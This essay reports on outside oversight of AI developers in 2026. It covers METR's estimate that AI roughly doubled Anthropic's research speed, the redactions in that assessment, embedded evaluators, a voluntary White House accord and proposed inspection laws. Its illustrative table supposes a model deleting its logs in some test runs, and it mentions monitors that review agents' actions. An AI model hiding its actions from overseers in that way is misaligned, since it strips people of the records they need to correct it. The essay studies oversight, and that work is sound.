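METR had much more time at Anthropic. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, it measured how fast the company's research was speeding up, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

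Anthropic let METR see benchmark scores for unreleased models, along with figures on computing, headcount and the efficiency of its training methods. METR also read internal surveys and held about 15 interviews with key staff. The agreed scope of the interviews excluded the most sensitive subjects, and Anthropic refused a few requests for data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received direct access to the unreleased models.

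METR's main finding was that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had become roughly twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 times or 3 times. Part of the evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index had risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate.

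That figure depends on some debatable choices. Under other assumptions, most of which fitted the data about equally well, METR got figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from every developer, it got 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's progress before October 2025 looked slower than it was, which would make the later speed-up look too large. On the other hand, the index covers only work that someone can score, and METR had other evidence, including much that it could not publish.

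METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress had doubled, the other 20% would have brought Anthropic to about 1.2 times its old speed without AI's help. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. They may have been right about some tasks, but a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour still has to wait for the computers to run it, and the result may be useless.

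### What Anthropic's August report left out

METR could also compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. It was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that the overall speedup might plausibly have passed 2. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

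The public sentence was defensible, since the estimate was below 2 and Anthropic thought the true figure was probably lower still. But METR thought the sentence understated the acceleration, and that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2". The difference mattered in practice because Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In a securities filing on 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

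Without METR, only someone at Anthropic could have noticed how the two versions differed, and they would have had to leak a confidential report to tell the public. This is probably the best example so far of an evaluator doing a whistleblower's job with the company's permission.

In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it agreed partly because of its own tests of the model, and that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

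The November assessment is much harder for other people to check, because Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence from a report of about 100 pages. METR listed which kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement much more than was ideal. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outside experts might therefore have reached a different conclusion if they could have read the full report.

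Anthropic and OpenAI had redacted less in earlier work. METR (2025) judged that Anthropic's redactions to a report on sabotage by its models were justified on balance. In both the early 2026 pilot study of four companies and the Hugging Face investigation, METR reported no important redactions beyond those it pointed out. All three reviews concerned models that might misbehave. The November assessment concerned how Anthropic improves its models, which is far more valuable information to a competitor. If people worry most about AI that speeds up AI research, evaluations will keep involving the companies' most valuable secrets.

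### Evaluators need the company's consent

Nobody can make a developer admit METR, so a company can decide whether to let its evaluators in, which period they study, whom they interview, what they publish and whether to invite them back. METR says it does not accept payment for its evaluations, so it doesn't have the obvious conflict of interest of an auditor who depends on a client's fees. But it still depends on companies for access, without which it has little to evaluate.

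A company with something to hide could exploit this. METR said the practices in its 2025 review would not be robust to a developer trying to game them. An evaluator can notice a missing table only if something else in the records refers to it. OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for METR, may also have made some staff warier of volunteering information that evaluators haven't asked for.

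Voluntary access also gives an uneven picture of the industry. Anthropic opened its records, and headlines followed about how fast it was accelerating while its chief executive was calling for a slowdown. No outside evaluator seems to have published a comparable estimate for OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI. Readers could easily conclude that Anthropic is the company to worry about, when it may just be the one that let someone measure its pace. Fewer companies will consent to such access if investors and politicians punish those that do.

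### Embedded evaluators

The next step is to embed outside evaluators in AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed this in September 2026, and OpenAI promised to do something similar. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work. This arrangement is separate from the November assessment, which began earlier.

Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of the company's risk teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. According to CNA, METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can still require redactions within narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

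Anthropic is developing three levels of access:

1. Evaluators look into a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report on these terms.
2. Evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute in public.
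3. Evaluators work almost as employees, with similar publishing rights to the second level. Only METR has this access.

UA.News' *Anthropic відкрила шістьом дослідникам METR доступ рівня співробітників*, a summary of TechCrunch's reporting, says that Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners permanently at the largest banks. Like a resident examiner, METR's team can see a problem develop over months instead of having to reconstruct it afterwards. But Anthropic, unlike a bank, can choose its examiner, put some of its records off limits and end the arrangement.

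An evaluator who is there every day is much harder to mislead than one who visits for six days, because staff can mention things over lunch that they would leave out of a formal answer. But evaluators who share an office with the people they assess may come to see things as those people do, much as a company's own reviewers might. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every nuclear power plant and, partly to prevent this, moves them after at most seven years.

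The known terms of OpenAI's November programme are more restrictive, since OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo's assessors may speak to and limits what the assessors can publish. Reuters reported in October that both companies wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, although Anthropic had become more open as talks went on. Both programmes are too new to judge by their results.

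Giving more people access to secrets gives attackers more targets. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers had stolen a key that let them run up charges on public AI models, and that in May others had probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. A foreign intelligence service that can't break into Anthropic might well try a small nonprofit that holds some of the same information.

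### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a voluntary agreement with four layers of control:

- controls on the models themselves during training and use, including controls to stop them hacking into other systems
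- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The third layer was new in that six competing companies had all promised to let an outsider check their safeguards. But each company picks its own auditor, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no single method of testing. The companies will meet regularly to work out standards.

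The auditor reports whether the controls work as intended, which is a narrower question than whether the model is safe. If a company intends its monitors to review 1% of what its agents do, an auditor could truthfully report that they do so, whether or not that is enough. The findings go to the board committee, and the four layers don't include publishing them. Directors could therefore learn much more about the safety team's work from an audit without the public learning anything.

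The accord is not legally enforceable. Its text says it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into laws or regulations, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms for the companies more critically, ending with "police yourselves".

Requiring audits, whether by accord or by law, also poses a practical difficulty. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined OpenAI's blueprint for federal regulation and concluded that the blueprint's third-party audits would rely on methods that do not exist yet. Auditors have no settled rules, like those accountants use to check a company's books, for how many hours of testing would justify saying that a model won't deceive its monitors.

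### Government testers and inspectors

The US government already tests some models before release, also by agreement with the companies. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Government testers may have access to classified knowledge about weapons that METR doesn't have, and no company pays their salaries.

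The public learns very little from this testing. In August the White House discussed its framework for vetting new models with several companies and decided not to publish it. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that only a select group of companies would know the details, and that taking part was voluntary. It makes sense to keep some test questions secret, since a developer could train a model to pass them. There seems to be less reason to hide what kinds of danger the government tests for, or what happens when a model fails.

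The SAFE AI Act would go much further and put government evaluators inside AI companies. The Transformer newsletter's December 2026 article *The strongest AI bills yet* describes it as a discussion draft with one Republican backer. It would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow, and developers would be liable if their models took unintended actions against third parties.

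Two other proposals in Congress would also create a regulator and a system of evaluations, but the SAFE AI Act differs from them in having resident inspectors. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has "Independent Evaluation" in its full name, but according to Transformer, the revised version sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, but that requirement alone would do little about models they use only internally.

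None of the three was law in early December. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, most of its measures would not start until 18 months later, in July 2028. Jacob Coxon thought AI could be out of control by the end of 2027. If that forecast is close to right, the inspectors would arrive too late, but if it is five years too early, 18 months is a reasonable time to hire and train people for a difficult job.

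Government inspectors would not need a company's consent, but they would not necessarily tell the public more. Nuclear inspectors publish most of their findings, while bank examiners keep most of theirs confidential, partly to avoid causing bank runs. Congress would have to decide which practice AI inspectors should follow. Placing inspectors inside every leading AI company would also give the government a good deal of power, including over companies that had criticised it.

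### Confidential staff interviews

An evaluator with access to every file could still miss things nobody wrote down, such as an order to stop looking into a bad result. The evaluator could learn about these by asking staff in private.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (July 2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways for countries to check whether others are following rules on large-scale AI. Three use hardware built into AI chips or attached to them, and three rely on people, through means such as whistleblower programmes and interviews. A country might evade any one of these checks, but evading all six would be much harder. The paper is about governments, but the same reasoning applies to an evaluator checking a single company.

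For interviews to work, the evaluator needs a full list of staff and must choose whom to interview. It talks to many people, each alone, asks them all the same basic questions, and compares their answers with each other and with the records. It then reports what it learned without saying who said it. To hide a problem, someone would need every interviewee who knew about it to tell the same false story without knowing what the others had been asked.

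Employees need much less courage to answer an evaluator's questions than to blow the whistle. The engineer with the deleted logs would not have to decide to approach anyone, and answering a direct question honestly is easier than making an unprompted accusation. If the evaluator interviewed 100 people that month, being one of them would reveal nothing. The engineer would be less protected if only three people saw the logs, because the company could guess the source from the finding.

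An evaluator is much more likely to learn of a concealed problem if it interviews many staff. Suppose that 40 of a company's 2,000 staff know it has concealed a failed test. An evaluator that interviewed 15 people at random would have a 26% chance of reaching at least one of the 40. With 100 interviews, the chance would be 87%. But if each of the 40 had only a 30% chance of being frank, the chance of hearing about the test in 100 interviews would be only 45%. METR's 15 or so interviews at Anthropic did better than random ones would have, because they were with key staff. But choosing people for what they know makes it easier for the company to work out who said what.

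Frightened people may refuse to talk, and the refusal is hard to interpret. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, UN inspectors had the right to interview Iraqi scientists in private, but many of the scientists would speak only with an official or a tape recorder in the room. Some governments took this as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, but investigators later found no active programmes to make them. The scientists may simply have feared that the regime would suspect them of disclosing something.

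Lying to a federal official in an official inquiry is a crime, so a government inspector could expect more careful answers than METR can. But METR may seem less threatening to someone who wants to discuss a worry without starting an investigation. Either way, staff would need a written promise from the company that its confidentiality agreements did not apply to the interview. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews, but Apollo's terms at OpenAI fall far short of that. As long as the company picks the interviewees, an evaluator can learn a lot about how the systems work but can't treat silence about a problem as evidence that there isn't one.

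### Telling the public, evaluators and regulators different things

Some findings are too dangerous to publish. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government that they had found weaknesses in cryptography that people currently use. In early December, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause such research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

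The argument for withholding the details is strong. Banks, hospitals and governments can take years to replace an encryption system. A published method of attack could not be withdrawn, and it would work until they finished. Criminals and foreign governments can also record encrypted messages now and use the method to read them later.

Secrecy has drawbacks here too, because outsiders cannot check the companies' claim that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. A hospital deciding whether to buy new encryption this year would want to know how weak its current system is. The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it spies on foreign communications as well as protecting American ones, and a flaw that nobody else knows about is useful to it. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser has argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, since nobody can assume that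 a discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies.

Anthropic handled a different set of results more openly. On 30 November it published four papers on lattice cryptography, a newer type designed to resist quantum computers. One paper described an attack, but a panel of cryptographers read it and found that the attack did not break the US standards. The US standards agency then said it remained confident in them. Outsiders could check this within days because the method was public.

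Companies can disclose the existence of a danger separately from its details, and give each to the people who need it. The table shows one reasonable way to do this.

| Finding | The public | An outside evaluator | A regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model deleted its logs in 4 of 200 test runs | The rate, and what the company did about it | The logs and the design of the test | The same, with power to demand more |
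| AI is doubling the speed of a company's research | The estimate and how uncertain it is | The figures behind it, including those for unreleased models | The evaluator's full report |
| Widely used encryption has a flaw | Which systems to replace, and how urgently | A few vetted cryptographers confirm that the flaw is real | The full method, to protect its own systems |

Withholding evidence works best when people can act on the conclusion alone. A hospital can replace its encryption without knowing how the attack works. But a legislator deciding whether to slow down AI research needs to be persuaded that the research is dangerously fast, and Anthropic redacted the most persuasive evidence of this from METR's assessment. The case for redacting it is also weaker than the case for hiding an attack on encryption, because Anthropic did so partly for commercial advantage.

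Secrets also need an end date. Security researchers who find a flaw in a product commonly give its maker 90 days to fix it before publishing it. Encryption takes longer than that to replace, and training methods may stay valuable longer too, but a company could still agree in advance when to release a redacted passage, or let someone independent decide.

No regulator appears to have received METR's full report. SB 53 entitles California only to summaries of risk from internal use, and there is no federal AI regulator to request more. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the report, an idea he credits to the journalist Kelsey Piper. Members of Congress could then read the evidence without showing rival developers how to go faster, as long as no member leaked it.
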